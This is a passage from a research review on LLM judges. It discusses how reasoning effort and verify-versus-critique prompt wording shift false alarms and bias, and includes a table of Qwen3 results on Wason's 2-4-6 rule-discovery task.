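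Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated the main experiment on the two Qwen models with reasoning switched on. Even without an earlier exchange, reasoning reduced the rate of false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% in one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily produce more imaginary faults on problems that a judge can solve.

Longer reasoning made these judges better, but the earlier repair still affected them about as much in relative terms. Compared with the control for length, it removed 20% and 18% of the remaining false alarms, close to the 22% and 14% it had removed without reasoning. In the convention used for approval, c moved by −0.09 and −0.06, and d′ hardly moved.

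### Prompt type and reasoning effort together

A critique prompt and longer reasoning might reinforce each other, or one might make the other redundant. The closest test of this used a task other than judging. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that a set of three numbers, such as 2-4-6, fits a hidden rule, then proposes other sets, is told whether each one fits, and tries to guess the rule. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers. A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tries only 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 will be told yes each time and never discover that the guess is too narrow.

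Jhaveri and colleagues adapted a prompt that had helped people. With this prompt, the player has to pick a property of the last set and propose a new set with the opposite property. Three Qwen3 models played with thinking on and with it off. The table gives the share of 80 games in which each model found the rule. The figure in brackets is the ratio of tests that went against the model's current guess to tests that fitted it.

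| Model | Thinking off: plain prompt | Opposites prompt | Thinking on: plain prompt | Opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) |

Thinking helped all three models find more rules, but with the plain prompt it also made them test their guesses less often against cases that should fail. The opposites prompt raised success by 14 to 20 percentage points with thinking on and by 0 to 6 points with it off. Averaged over this prompt and a similar one, success across all six models that used thinking rose from 42% to 56%. Results were mixed for models without thinking. Longer reasoning did not make these models look for evidence against their guesses, but it let them make better use of an instruction to do so.

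This is suggestive for judges, but a player in the game receives new evidence after every test, while a judge without tools has only the answer it is judging. The game also has no equivalent of a false rejection. A test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower, so the figures in brackets are an imperfect measure of bias.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that high reasoning effort helped little once the prompt was good, but both of its prompts asked the judge to look for omissions, so it did not compare verifying with critiquing. Naik and colleagues' prompt for rigid checking made GPT-5.2 too strict even at high effort, so more reasoning does not reliably counteract such an instruction.

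None of these studies tests both a prompt to verify an answer and a prompt to find faults in it, each at low and high reasoning effort, on the same set of correct and wrong answers. Without that experiment, nobody can say whether longer reasoning corrects the bias introduced by a question's wording or amplifies it.

If a judge uses extra reasoning to support whatever the question suggests, its verdicts under the two prompts should move further apart as effort rises. The verify prompt would produce more approvals and the critique prompt more rejections, for correct and wrong answers alike. If the judge uses the reasoning to test the answer, the verdicts should move closer together, with H rising under the critique prompt and F falling under the verify prompt.
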